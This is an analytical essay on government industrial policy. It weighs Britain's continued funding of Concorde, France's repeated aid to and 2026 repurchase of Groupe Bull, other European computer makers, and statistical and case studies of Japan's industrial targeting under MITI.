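Any benefit from Concorde has to be weighed against what it displaced. Michell counted Britain's withdrawal from the Airbus programme in 1969 as one of the losses Concorde caused. In December 1970 the Cabinet refused to fund the BAC 3-11, a British wide-bodied jet, partly because it could not afford both that and Concorde. Engineers could have learned to build subsonic airliners by building one. Airbus also avoided Concorde's management by committee, so some of the lessons it took from Concorde may have been about what not to do. If Concorde's skills did pass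 to Airbus, France probably gained more than Britain, which paid half the cost but had only about 40% of the airframe work.

### Why Britain kept paying

The treaty is the best explanation for the decisions of the 1960s. In January 1968 ministers expected withdrawal to save about £200 million but to cost £50 million in payments to British firms and perhaps £200 million in damages to France. On those figures, leaving was worthwhile only if the chance of paying the full damages was below 75%, and the government's lawyers put it much higher. They advised waiting until 1969, when poor sales might give Britain legal grounds to leave.

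By 1974 the treaty was a weaker obstacle to cancellation. Denza recalled that government lawyers thought Britain could get out of it, because the rise in oil prices and the collapse of airlines' options to buy Concorde had fundamentally changed the circumstances. But Ken Binning, who ran the project in the trade department, recalled that the risk of having to pay compensation was still high. The Cabinet leaned towards cancelling if France agreed, but France wanted three more aircraft. In July 1974 Harold Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to build only the 16 already under way.

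Sakade argues that staying in the Concorde project cost Britain more than paying France to let it leave would have. Johnman and Lynch describe the prevailing belief at the time, which was the opposite, in *A treaty too far?* (2002). Britain had spent only £40 million by June 1966, and the highest estimate of damages in 1970 was £230 million, far below the final bill of £880 million. But if France had finished the aircraft alone, the damages would have risen with its costs. Sakade is therefore right if France would have given up or lost in court, but may well be wrong otherwise.

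The refinancing argument, that finishing a bad project can lose less than stopping it, has little support in the files. In June 1966 Britain still had to pay about £210 million for development, and Trend expected sales to return £35 million at most. In September 1970 he told the Cabinet that further spending would lose money even on the most favourable assumptions and with everything already spent written off. Continuing made financial sense only because of the damages Britain might owe for stopping.

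The remaining reasons for continuing Concorde were political, and they went beyond prestige. Benn told the Cabinet in 1974 that Concorde was the only British product "supremely better than anything else on offer in the world". He also represented Bristol, where British workers built it. An official study that year found that cancellation would leave the aircraft industry as a whole largely unaffected, so the jobs argument was much stronger in Bristol than nationally. Ministers also wanted French goodwill while Britain was negotiating to join the European Economic Community, although Foreign Office officials thought in 1970 that leaving Concorde would make little difference to the talks. In a 1971 review, the Cabinet's new policy unit called Concorde "a commercial disaster" but still recommended continuing for political reasons.

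In 1965 the British government kept Concorde but cancelled three British military aircraft, including the TSR-2, none of which had a foreign partner. In 1971 Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner, which had no treaty behind it either. This rough comparison suggests that having a partner made cancellation harder, but the cases were not independent. Jenkins had warned the Cabinet that the British Aircraft Corporation could not survive losing both the TSR-2 and Concorde, so ending one was a reason to keep the other. Studying a project famous for its failure also cannot show how often governments stop bad projects in time, because projects stopped early are less likely to be remembered.

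## Company histories of Groupe Bull and other European computer makers

Britain and France could end Concorde after building 16 aircraft, but government support for a computer maker has no such end point, because the company needs new products every few years and may need money for each. France first had to decide what to do about Bull in 1964, and in March 2026 it took the company into state ownership for the second time.

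### From General Electric to nationalisation

Compagnie des Machines Bull started out making punch-card machines. In the 1950s its small computers briefly challenged those of IBM, the American company that dominated the industry. By early 1964 Bull was close to bankruptcy, which Time magazine blamed on outdated management. General Electric (GE) offered about $40 million for 20% of the shares, but the finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, blocked the sale and called for "a purely French solution". Nobody found one, and later that year GE bought half of the firm for $43 million, according to Time's *France: More Cash for Bull*. Bull kept losing money. If both figures are right, the delay let GE buy a stake two and a half times as large for almost the same price.

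With Bull half American, the French state set out to create a new computer industry. It launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to supply national defence and reduce dependence on the United States, according to Bull's company history. The plan's main firm was the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), which combined the computer businesses of several French electrical groups. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, describes how officials hoped to avoid an "arsenal", an industry that the state funds, directs and buys from as it does with weapons. They created one anyway, with the government as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer.

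GE sold its computer business, including Bull, to the American firm Honeywell in 1970. Five years later the French government arranged for CII to merge with Honeywell Bull under French control. In 1982 President Mitterrand's government nationalised the merged company, which then took over Sems, a French maker of minicomputers (machines small and cheap enough for a single department or laboratory).

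### The losses and aid of the early 1990s

Bull last made a net profit in 1988. The next year it bought Zenith Data Systems, an American maker of personal computers, which became its biggest loss-maker. Sales fell from 35 billion francs in 1990 to 30 billion in 1992, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 October 1994* (1994). At the end of 1992 Bull owed more than 10 billion francs, about 27 times its shareholders' funds. Those funds were positive only because the accounts included 2.5 billion francs that the state did not pay until February 1993.

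In 1992 the Commission had approved 4 billion francs of new capital for Bull and 2.68 billion for research. Michael Heseltine, the British trade minister, warned that the decision would start a subsidy race, according to The Independent's *Heseltine attacks EC approval of state aid for Bull*. The Commission learned of the 2.5 billion francs from the press, because France had not notified it. In December 1993 France announced another 8.6 billion, most of it from the state and the rest from state-owned France Télécom, and paid 5.5 billion before the Commission had ruled. The *Commission Decision of 26 January 1994* (1994) ordered France to stop further payments.

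The European Commission judged whether the 11.1 billion francs was aid by asking whether a private investor would have paid it. France argued that closing Bull would cost the state even more, which is the refinancing argument from soft-budget theory. The Commission answered that a shareholder can lose only what it has put into its shares, and that the state had not guaranteed Bull's other debts. It thought France was confusing its role as an owner with its responsibility for social policy. It added that if French law did make the state liable for everything, a private investor in that position would have acted much sooner.

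That is a good answer about investors, but it doesn't settle whether the rescue was good policy, because a government bears some of the cost of unemployment whether or not it owns shares.

The decisions of Bull's private shareholders were clearer evidence of its prospects. IBM put in no new money and let its stake shrink from 5.7% to 2.1%. The Japanese company NEC paid 379 million francs to keep its 4.4%, but the Commission noted that NEC had another reason to invest, since the stake helped it reach public buyers in France and elsewhere in Europe.

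The Commission concluded that the money for Bull was state aid but approved it. France had to complete a restructuring plan and, as part of its planned privatisation of the company, bring in an industrial partner or sell some of Bull's businesses. Roughly 7 billion francs of the money covered accumulated losses.

### The last payment and the next one

In December 1993, replying to a deputy's written question in the Assemblée nationale (*Question écrite n° 7003*), the French government said it would recapitalise Bull one last time. It gave the Commission the same assurance in September 1994.

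Bull made a profit in 1995, and France brought in NEC, Motorola and Dai Nippon Printing as shareholders before listing the company on the stock exchange in 1997. But Bull was losing money again by 1999. It tried to sell its loss-making services business, but the fall in technology shares ruined the plan. Its net loss for 2001 was €544 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 November 2002* (2003).

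On 31 December 2001 France granted Bull a loan of €100 million, again without notifying the Commission first. By June 2002 the loan had reached €450 million. France said €134 million would cover operating losses and €319 million would repay banks and bondholders. About 70% of the loan therefore replaced private lenders, most of whom were cutting off credit.

Bull couldn't repay its state loan by the June 2003 deadline, and the Commission took France to court. European rules also barred France from giving Bull restructuring aid until the end of 2004, ten years after the previous package. France therefore planned to pay Bull €517 million at that point, equal to the loan with interest, after Bull had repaid the loan. The trade report *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY* called this a "virtual transaction", because its real effect was to free Bull from the debt.

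The terms were harsher than in 1994. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 December 2004* (2005), France was to receive 23.5% of Bull's pre-tax profits for eight years, a right valued at €50 million to €60 million. Holders of €204 million in convertible bonds gave up about 90% of their claims. Existing shareholders, managers and new investors put in €44 million.

Bull's budget constraint was probably soft in Kornai's sense. Nobody has shown what its managers expected in 2000, but they had little reason to believe that the 1994 payment would be the last. The Commission's conditions forced Bull to sell businesses and find private owners, but they didn't make it credible that the state would refuse further aid.

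### Atos and the purchase of 2026

The French technology company Atos took over Bull in 2014. It paid €4.90 a share in the final stage, according to a notice from the French market regulator, the AMF (*Résultat de l'offre publique de retrait suivie d'un retrait obligatoire*, 2014). That price valued all of Bull at about €600 million.

Atos later got into serious financial trouble, which put Bull's supercomputer business at risk. France has relied on simulation since it stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996, and a 2024 report by the French Sénat described Atos's high-performance computing as an essential link in the nuclear deterrent. The state made a firm offer for the business in June 2025, which Atos (2025) valued at up to €410 million, and the two sides signed an agreement on 31 July.

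The French state completed its purchase of Bull on 31 March 2026. Atos (2026) put the price at up to €404 million, of which €104 million depended on later results. The state now owns all of Bull, which has more than 3,000 employees and had revenue of about €720 million in 2025, according to Bull (2026).

The defence argument is stronger than the 1993 argument for rescuing a general computer maker. A country that cannot test its weapons may reasonably pay extra for a domestic supplier of the machines that simulate them. Bull says its factory in Angers is the only supercomputer plant in Europe. In October it opened a new production building there as part of an €80 million reconstruction (Bull, 2026).

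Bull still depends heavily on public customers. In August the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, and a consortium of public partners chose it to supply a €387.8 million supercomputer in Finland, according to Bull (2026). The order is worth more than half of Bull's 2025 revenue. But public orders are not always reserved for European companies, and EuroHPC bought the site's previous supercomputer from an American manufacturer.

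### What France paid

The 1993 parliamentary question was about a book by Jean-Pierre Brulé, a former chairman of Bull, who estimated that 25 years of computer policy had cost taxpayers 42 billion francs by the end of 1992. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied the figure. It said that Brulé's sums covered capital and research aid to several companies and were hard to combine. The table lists the main kinds of support separately.

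| Support | Period | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equity from the state and France Télécom | 1982 to 1992 | 13.5 billion francs (€2.06 billion) |
| Further equity from both | 1993 to 1994 | 11.1 billion francs (€1.69 billion) |
| Research aid approved by the Commission | 1992 | 2.68 billion francs (€0.41 billion) |
| Rescue loan, cancelled in effect by the 2004 aid | 2001 to 2004 | €450 million, plus €67 million in interest |
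| Reserved public orders | From 1966 | No known total |

The four known sums total about €4.6 billion, before interest and without adjusting for inflation. This is a minimum, because it leaves out CII and most research aid. Adding the later equity and the loan to Brulé's figure gives about €8.5 billion, though his francs may be adjusted for inflation. Neither total includes the 2026 purchase, because the state received a company in return.

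Taxpayers certainly lost money on the earlier support. Atos's price for all of Bull in 2014 was only about 13% of the lower total, and the state had owned just 2.9% of the company since 2004.

Reserved orders could change these totals considerably. Bull sold about 10 billion francs' worth of products and services a year in France in the early 1990s. If public bodies bought 40% of that and paid 10% too much, the hidden subsidy would have been about 360 million francs a year, enough to exceed the research aid in the table within eight years.

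### Assured customers and ageing products

The overpayment may matter less than the effect of reserved orders on what a company designs. A ministry that runs its payroll on a Bull mainframe has programs that work only with Bull's operating system. When the ministry outgrows the machine, it wants a bigger one that runs the same programs. Bull can count on the order, so its engineers build that machine. A small manufacturer that would prefer a cheap computer for its warehouse isn't a customer, and Bull has no pressing reason to find out what the manufacturer needs.

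The computer market moved towards minicomputers in the 1970s, led by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and towards personal computers in the 1980s. In 2001 public bodies still accounted for 40% of Bull's customers, and 17% of its turnover came from servers that ran its own operating system. Bull's share of the European server market was only about 3%. The European Commission found that Bull had invested heavily in internet technologies and picked markets in which it was unsuccessful.

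France had engineers who could design small computers. CII built a successful minicomputer, the Mitra 15, in 1971, and the small French firm R2E sold a microprocessor-based computer, the Micral, in 1973. But when CII merged with Honeywell Bull, the minicomputers went to another French group, Thomson, which put them into a company called Sems. The champion lost its most promising line because of how the government and its industrial partners divided up the industry, and reserved orders played little part.

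Comparing peripherals with mainframes under the Plan Calcul offers some support for the argument about assured customers. Buyers of disk drives, printers and other peripherals invited bids and could choose among many suppliers. Mounier-Kuhn found in *Les périphériques, un objet central* that this kept competition alive. The plan's peripherals champion, SPERAC, was weak and did not last long. Its customers had alternatives, and the state let it go. But peripherals were also cheaper to develop than mainframes, so more firms could have survived in that market anyway.

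The stronger objection is that American companies without reserved orders made the same mistake. DEC and Wang both kept their own designs too long when customers turned to standard personal computers. Loyal private customers can mislead a company as much as loyal ministries can. Public support probably matters more after the mistake has been made. Wang filed for bankruptcy in 1992 and had to shrink, while the French state gave Bull 11.1 billion francs over the following two years.

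### Unidata

In 1973 CII joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in Unidata, which was to build a common range of mainframes. Hilger (2008) recounts in *The European Enterprise as a "Fortress"* that the press called it Europe's answer to the American challenge. The venture ended within two years.

Works in Progress blames Unidata's failure on a lack of clear leadership. Each partner pushed its own hardware and software, and engineers duplicated one another's work. Airbus also divided work between countries, but its partners built different, non-competing parts of one aircraft under central control of design and sales. Unidata's members already made competing computers, so choosing one design meant discarding the work of another member's engineers.

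Control was also a problem. Grosch's *Checkup Time III*, a column written at the time, described Siemens as dominating the venture. France then chose to merge CII with Honeywell Bull, which created a larger company that was under French control but dependent on American technology. Airbus had survived Britain's departure because France and West Germany were both determined to go on. Unidata had no such committed partners once CII left. Philips gave up mainframes, and Siemens turned to Fujitsu of Japan for its largest machines.

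In 1985, Bull, Siemens, Philips, Nixdorf, Olivetti and Britain's ICL agreed to standardise much of their minicomputer software (Anders and Hudson, 1985, *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM*). This was a more modest form of cooperation that required no common factory or chief executive, but it came more than a decade after the European market had split into incompatible systems.

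### ICL

Britain created International Computers Limited (ICL) in 1968 by encouraging its two main computer makers to merge. The government provided £13.5 million for research and paid £3.5 million for about a tenth of the shares. Until around 1980, it also ordered large computers for central government from ICL without inviting competing bids.

The merger brought together two incompatible ranges of computers. ICL needed a new range to replace both, and it launched the first machines in that range, the 2900 series, in 1974. The government contributed another £40 million during this period. ICL entered the market for small business computers mainly by buying the international operations of the American firm Singer Business Machines in 1976.

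ICL nearly collapsed in 1981. Margaret Thatcher's government guaranteed £200 million of bank loans, and new managers bought chip technology from Fujitsu instead of trying to develop everything in-house. They also concentrated on fewer kinds of customer, such as retailers and local councils. ICL recovered and was profitable for the rest of the decade. Fujitsu bought 80% of it in 1990, and ICL won the contract for the Post Office's Horizon system in 1996.

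ICL did better after losing its protected orders than Bull did while it was state-owned. It is hard to tell how much the change in purchasing contributed, because ICL got new managers, a loan guarantee and Japanese technology at almost the same time. Unlike state ownership, the guarantee gave ICL time without giving it a permanent owner it could ask for more capital, which probably helped.

### Would IBM have won anyway?

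In mainframes, a good explanation for the failure of Europe's champions is that nobody could catch IBM. GE sold its computer business in 1970, and RCA gave up the next year. Both American companies had engineers, money and the world's largest home market. A French firm founded in 1966 had poor odds however the government treated it.

IBM's lead explains less about the rest of the industry. DEC grew rapidly by selling minicomputers, and IBM made net losses in 1991 and 1992. Foreign companies could also compete with the Americans. Japanese companies, which had strong government support of their own, accounted for about 25% of world computer production in the early 1990s. Europe's industry accounted for 10%, and local firms controlled only a third of that, according to a French ministry's answer to the Assemblée nationale.

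The European firms also had different degrees of protection, which allows a rough test.

| Company | Public support | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CII and Bull | Repeated capital injections, research aid, favoured orders, state ownership | Repeated rescues; sold to Atos in 2014; bought by the state in 2026 |
| ICL | Arranged merger, research aid, reserved orders until about 1980 | Near collapse, recovery, sale to Fujitsu |
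| Siemens | Research grants, and a rich parent company | Computer business passed to Fujitsu by 2009 |
| Nixdorf | Comparatively little | Success in small business computers until the late 1980s; sold to Siemens in 1990 |
| Olivetti | Comparatively little | Success in personal computers in the 1980s; left the business in 1997 |

None of the five companies remained an independent, general computer maker. Protection alone doesn't explain Bull's failure, because Nixdorf and Olivetti were less protected and didn't last either. However, those two found growing markets while CII and ICL were concentrating on mainframes, and they cost taxpayers much less when they failed. When Olivetti needed money in the early 1990s, it raised about 1 billion francs from its shareholders. Bull received more than 15 billion, nearly all of it from the state and France Télécom.

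Five companies are too few to show how much of this difference protection caused. Governments gave the most help to firms that were already weak, and Bull was nearly bankrupt two years before the Plan Calcul began. The companies also differed in their products, managers and parent groups, so there are about as many possible explanations as cases. The comparison does rule out the claim that IBM's lead left no European firm a chance in any part of the market.

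The industry's pace of change may explain more than either IBM or protection. Works in Progress argues that governments do better at supporting companies in established markets where technology changes gradually. Those conditions suited Airbus, but ICL took six years to bring out a new range of mainframes, and by then many buyers wanted minicomputers.

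## Statistical studies of Japan's industrial targeting

Japan offers many more cases than Europe's five computer makers because its government favoured some industries over others for decades and recorded by how much. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein 1993; journal version 1996) uses such records to test the belief that MITI had picked the industries of the future. Beason and Weinstein found that a disproportionate share of the support went to slow-growing industries, and found no evidence that the support raised productivity.

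### Measuring favour and efficiency

Beason and Weinstein studied 13 broad industries and four kinds of support: cheap loans from the Japan Development Bank, subsidies, tax relief, and protection through tariffs and quotas. They compared each industry's treatment with the average for all industries. Pinkovskiy (2008) explains in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* that capital and workers move towards an industry when it becomes more profitable than the others, so a benefit that every industry gets doesn't favour any of them. If the Development Bank supplies 10% of steelmakers' loans and 4% of the average industry's, steel's score is the difference, 6 percentage points.

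They then asked whether industries with high scores became more efficient, as measured by the growth of total factor productivity:

$$g_{TFP} = g_Y - s_L\,g_L - (1-s_L)\,g_K$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_L$ and $g_K$ are the growth rates of output, labour and capital, and $s_L$ is the share of income that goes to labour. Suppose output grows by 10% a year, labour by 2% and capital by 8%, and labour's share is 60%. Productivity then grows by 5.6%. If cheap loans raise capital growth to 13% and output growth to 12%, productivity still grows by 5.6%, so the industry is no more efficient than it would have been without the loans.

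Beason and Weinstein found that government support drew capital and labour into the favoured industries. But when they compared productivity growth with the support an industry had received one and five years earlier, they found no gain and, if anything, a negative association. They repeated the calculation 13 times, leaving out a different industry each time, to check that no single heavily aided industry was producing the result.

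Much of the support also went to industries with decreasing returns to scale, where doubling every input less than doubles output. The theoretical case for backing an aircraft maker depends on costs falling as production grows, so it doesn't apply to these industries.

These findings don't fit MITI's own account of how it chose industries. Okuno-Fujiwara lists the ministry's official criteria for 1960 to 1973: fast productivity growth, demand that would rise quickly as the world grew richer, and links to many other industries that would create jobs. Textiles and mining, which the government favoured for most of the postwar period, are hard to justify on the first two criteria.

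Two problems limit what this shows about Japanese policy as a whole. First, thirteen industries are very few when officials made their choices at a much finer level. "Transport equipment", for example, combines cars and ships. Second, the four measures leave out one of MITI's most important powers, its control over which firms could buy foreign technology. Kiyota and Okazaki (2005) report in *Foreign Technology Acquisition Policy and Firm Performance in Japan, 1957-1970* that electrical machinery, general machinery and chemicals accounted for 53% of the technologies that listed companies acquired abroad in that period. They argue that MITI used licences for growing industries, and that loans and subsidies went mainly to mature or declining ones and to infrastructure. Companies had to apply for licences, so the 53% partly reflects what they wanted. Still, looking only at loans and subsidies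 misses much of the support for growth industries.

### The same test in the 1990s

Pinkovskiy, then an undergraduate at Columbia University, applied the method to the 1990s, with advice from Weinstein on the definitions. The study tested the method on new data and did not check the original calculations. It covered 20 sectors, including services and farming, and left out protection on the grounds that little remained. The table gives some of the averages. The last three columns show how many percentage points each sector was above or below the average for the economy.

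| Sector | Productivity growth, % a year | Share of loans from the Development Bank | Tax relief | Net subsidies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical machinery | 8.0 | −0.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Finance | 1.6 | −3.6 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Mining | −1.6 | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.2 |
| Electricity, gas and water | −2.1 | 81.1 | −1.4 | −2.4 |
| Agriculture | −2.5 | −3.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Construction | −3.8 | −3.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |

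Support no longer favoured slow growers. Its correlations with productivity growth were all close to zero: −0.07 for loans, 0.14 for tax relief and 0.11 for subsidies.

In the regression, one extra percentage point of tax relief was associated with 0.198 points more productivity growth the following year. The figure was −0.005 for loans and 0.038 for subsidies. None of these estimates was statistically significant, and together the three kinds of support explained about 2% of the variation in productivity growth. Pinkovskiy concluded that support had no robust connection with productivity.

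That is a fair description of loans, but the result for tax relief is less clear. The margin of error around the estimate of 0.198 runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the benefit could be large. When Pinkovskiy left out mining, which had enormous tax breaks and shrinking productivity, the estimate rose to 0.807 and became highly significant. He suspected a flaw in the data, because the tax office reported a single figure for all machinery makers. Relief that went to struggling makers of general machinery might therefore look like relief for thriving electronics firms. Without any machinery makers, the estimate was 0.482, which was no longer significant but was still more than twice the original. It lost significance partly because fewer observations were left, so this result is weak evidence that tax relief did nothing.

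Weinstein also singled out tax in later work. In *Trade and Growth*, Lawrence and Weinstein (1999) studied Japanese manufacturing from 1964 to 1985 and allowed for research spending, accumulated experience and how far each industry lagged behind its American counterpart. Of the four policy tools, only the corporate tax rate had a significant effect. Tax relief may have worked better than loans because a firm benefits from it only when it makes a profit, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

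### How useful aid can look harmful

The main objection to all these comparisons is that governments choose which industries to help. In a hypothetical example, aid always adds 2 percentage points to an industry's productivity growth, and a ministry gives it to the three weakest of six industries.

| Industry | Growth without aid, % | Aided? | Growth observed, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radios | 6 | No | 6 |
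| Cars | 5 | No | 5 |
| Chemicals | 4 | No | 4 |
| Steel | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| Cloth | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| Coal | −1 | Yes | 1 |

The aided industries grow by 2% on average and the others by 5%. A researcher who sees only the last two columns would conclude that aid costs 3 points of growth, when it actually adds 2. The difference between the groups combines the effect of the aid with the gap that was there already:

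$$-3 = 2 + (0 - 5)$$

A researcher who also knows how fast each industry grew before the aid began can compare the changes in growth. If the aided industries went from 0% to 2% while the others stayed at 5%, the difference between the changes is 2 percentage points. This is the true effect of the aid if the aided industries would otherwise have stayed at 0%. But if they were in a temporary slump and would have recovered to 2% by themselves, the figures would be the same even though the aid had no effect.

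So the negative association that Beason and Weinstein found doesn't show that Japanese aid did harm, and the aid could even have helped. Their finding about who received the aid is much more reliable, because it describes where the money went and doesn't depend on an assumption about what would have happened without the aid.

### Licences, spindles and quotas

Studies of individual firms can come closer to establishing cause and effect, but Korenaga noted in *Are Picked up Losers Really Losers* that there are few of them. The 2005 licensing study followed companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which numbered 349 in 1957 and 1,150 by 1970. Together they acquired 1,702 foreign technologies. Until 1961, the government approved a purchase only if it judged the technology desirable for the economy. After that, it approved purchases unless they seemed harmful.

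While the rules were strict, a company's productivity did not affect its chances of acquiring technology, but past acquisitions improved them a lot. Efficient newcomers did better once the rules loosened. Kiyota and Okazaki nevertheless found that before 1961, companies that acquired technology increased output per worker 2.9 percentage points faster in the following year than companies that did not, and capital per worker 3.1 points faster. The estimated effect on total factor productivity was only 0.1 points.

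They interpret this to mean that licences led companies to install more machinery without making them more efficient overall. That is plausible, but the estimates aren't fully consistent with one another. If capital earns 40% of income, 3.1 points more capital per worker should add about 1.2 points to output per worker, which leaves more than half of the 2.9 points unexplained. The estimate for total factor productivity is also very imprecise, compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.9.

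The advantage disappeared after 1961. Kiyota and Okazaki acknowledge that some of it may have come from keeping the technology away from competitors. Such a licence can greatly benefit the company that gets it without doing much for the country.

In cotton spinning, the government protected the industry's structure. Spinners had too much capacity, and from 1959 the government ordered each firm to idle 7.5% of its first 7,000 spindles and 15% of the rest. A firm with 107,000 spindles therefore had to idle 14.5% of them, compared with 7.5% for a firm with 7,000. *Industrial Policy Cuts Two Ways* (Kiyota and Okazaki, 2009) covers more than 120 spinning firms a year from 1956 to 1964.

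The ten largest firms kept about 48% of output throughout, even though they were less productive than the small firms and falling further behind. From 1959 to 1964, total factor productivity fell by 0.72% a year at the large firms and rose by 0.35% a year at the small ones. Under open competition, the small firms would probably have taken some of the large firms' business. Seabright argues that growth depends on better plants replacing worse ones, and here the government was holding back that replacement.

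In a simple comparison, idling more spindles had no significant effect on a firm's productivity. When Kiyota and Okazaki accounted for the rule treating firms differently by size, the effect became significantly negative. Selection had concealed harm, the opposite of what it did in the invented example. Their correction used each firm's capital stock to predict how much it had to idle. This works only if capital affects productivity in no other way, which is a strong assumption for cotton mills.

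The removal of most import quotas in the early 1960s provides a broader test. In *Assessing the Effects of Japanese Industrial Policy Change during the 1960s*, Kiyota and Okazaki (2016) examined 227 industries from 1960 to 1969 and found that removing a quota had no significant effect on output per worker, although historians have often credited the policy with speeding up industrial growth. Output per worker was higher in industries that had lost their quotas, but the whole economy was booming, and the difference disappeared once they compared each industry with its own trend and with the others in the same year. Removing a quota also reduced output and employment, unless a tariff replaced it.

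Kiyota and Okazaki's *Effects of Industrial Policy on Productivity*, an earlier version of the work, found a positive but delayed effect on productivity in a sample of 100 industries. The conclusion changed when the sample grew, so it is not very secure.

Lawrence and Weinstein were more critical of protection. They found that it went with slower productivity growth before 1973 and made almost no difference afterwards. They credited competing imports with raising productivity in electrical machinery by about 35% as the market opened between 1970 and 1985. The link between protection and slower growth could have arisen because MITI lowered barriers only for industries that were already strong. Lawrence and Weinstein replied that this would link protection to the level of productivity, not its growth. That reply isn't quite sufficient, because MITI wanted to remove quotas when an industry was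 ready, and officials may have judged readiness by how fast the industry was improving.

### Research consortia

The most favourable results concern government-funded consortia in which competing companies did research together. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies that joined these consortia often spent more on research and got more out of each yen. Part of the gain came from knowledge passing between members.

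The estimated gain depends heavily on the method. A supplementary table to the published version, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), relates a company's yearly patent applications to its research spending and its participation. A one-unit rise in the measure of participation goes with about 1% more patents in the simplest model and nearly 10% more in a model that compares each company with itself over time.

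Companies with strong laboratories are the ones that join consortia, which biases comparisons with non-members in their favour. Branstetter and Sakakibara dealt with this in a later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, by counting patents in the technologies each consortium targeted, before, during and after the project, and by comparing members with similar companies that had stayed out. They gathered data on every government-sponsored consortium of companies they could find that was formed between 1980 and 1992, and about 145 were usable. The average budget was 9.6 billion yen at 1990 prices.

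Consortia did better when members had more to learn from each other, and somewhat worse when they sold competing products. They did best in basic research, though only 53 consortia had data on how basic their research was. Theory predicts a benefit under roughly these conditions from funding research across a group of firms, not from backing a single champion.

More patents don't necessarily mean more productivity. Companies may patent minor ideas, and the patent categories included inventions that were related to a consortium's goals but not part of them.

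### How close the studies come to showing cause

In their review of newer research, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik address the selection problem by looking for support that varied for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. For example, the blockade of British trade during the Napoleonic Wars protected cotton spinners in some French regions much more than in others, and officials had not chosen those regions for their promise. In *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (2021), Choi and Levchenko present causal evidence on a large South Korean programme.

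By this standard, the studies of 13 and 20 sectors show patterns but do not establish that policy caused them. The quota study comes closer, because foreign pressure forced Japan to remove quotas generally and the study compares each industry with itself over time. But MITI still influenced the order in which industries lost their quotas, and 163 of the 227 lost them within two years, which leaves little variation in timing to analyze. The later consortium study has a good comparison group, but companies chose whether to join.

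The largest estimated effects are for the 1983 law for depressed industries. Okazaki reports that total factor productivity growth rose by 10.4 percentage points a year in the designated industries, relative to the others, and growth in output per worker by 11.4 points. These effects are almost too large to believe, since three years at 10.4 points would raise productivity by more than a third. Many of the designated industries used a lot of energy, and the world oil price roughly halved in 1986, the last year of the data. Factories also look more productive when they return to full capacity, with or without government help. The law may well have helped, but probably by much less than Okazaki's estimates.

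The evidence on productivity is therefore weaker than either side of the debate usually suggests. No study reviewed here found that cheap loans or direct subsidies made Japanese industry more efficient, so there is no statistical support for the claim that they drove the postwar boom. There is also little evidence that they held Japan back, because aid went to industries that were already weak, which makes it look more harmful than it was. Tax relief and joint research have somewhat better results than loans and subsidies, and protection has somewhat worse ones.

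### Whether aid followed political influence

Pinkovskiy reads his own results and Beason and Weinstein's as evidence that political influence decided who got support. Agriculture, mining and textiles had powerful lobbies and did well for decades. Farmers were also among the most important voters for the Liberal Democratic Party, which governed Japan for most of the period. Governments that wanted growth would have had little reason to favour these sectors so consistently.

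The government might have had other reasons for this support, though. A government may help a shrinking industry because miners and weavers can't easily find other work. Utilities' 81-point lead in Development Bank loans probably reflects the cost of power stations, and Pinkovskiy himself attributes the finance subsidies to bank rescues.

The pattern of support also changed. In the high-growth years, some sectors came out ahead on most kinds of support. By the 1990s, mining ranked first for tax relief but only sixth for loans and eighth for subsidies, and sectors with generous loans tended to get less tax relief. Pinkovskiy suggests that each sector bargained for the kind of help it valued most. This is possible, but the theory doesn't rule out much if influence can explain both sectors that did well on most kinds of support and sectors that did well on only some.

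Neither study measured influence directly. A proper test would compare industries that were declining equally fast to see whether those with more voters in marginal districts, or larger political donations, received more support. The existing figures show convincingly that Japan often supported industries with poor prospects, and they make politics a likely reason. They can't show whether politicians directed the support to buy votes or producers captured the policy.

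## Case histories of Japanese cars, computers and chips

Averages across industries can't show how individual firms dealt with MITI. That relationship is the subject of the most influential account of Japanese policy, *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), in which the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson argued that a small, able bureaucracy had guided the country's growth. In Johnson's account, MITI's officials worked through private firms rather than replacing the market. They used loans, licences and "administrative guidance", which was informal advice that a firm had good reason to follow when the same officials controlled its imports.

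Benjamin Powell, a free-market economist writing for Econlib, argues that no planner can know in advance which industries a country should have, and that Japan grew because people saved a lot and the state taxed little. Japanese taxes were 18.9% of national income in 1970, compared with 31.3% in the United States. But the savings explanation isn't independent of industrial policy, since the state used postal savings to fund cheap loans to favoured industries.

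The case histories allow a narrower test. MITI often had a definite plan for an industry, so we can see whether firms followed it and what happened when they didn't.

### Cars

In 1961 MITI announced a plan to reduce the number of carmakers to at most three. According to Okuno-Fujiwara, one would mass-produce ordinary cars, another would make specialty cars and the third would make minicars. Powell says the aim was two firms, Toyota and Nissan. Officials believed that competition in industries like carmaking left too many small firms with too much capacity, and Japan was about to open its market to much larger foreign companies.

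A 1962 bill would have given MITI wide powers to reorganise industries. Private business, especially banks, opposed it, and it never became law. The carmakers also resisted MITI's plan for their industry, and around 1990 Japan still had ten of them, nine of which mass-produced cars. MITI had more success with voluntary mergers, such as Nissan's with Prince in 1966.

In 1961, Honda made motorcycles and had never sold a car. The government's plan to limit entry into the car industry would have shut it out, so Honda rushed a small truck and a sports car to market in 1963 to establish itself as a carmaker before any law could pass. In 1982, it became the first Japanese company to build cars in the United States.

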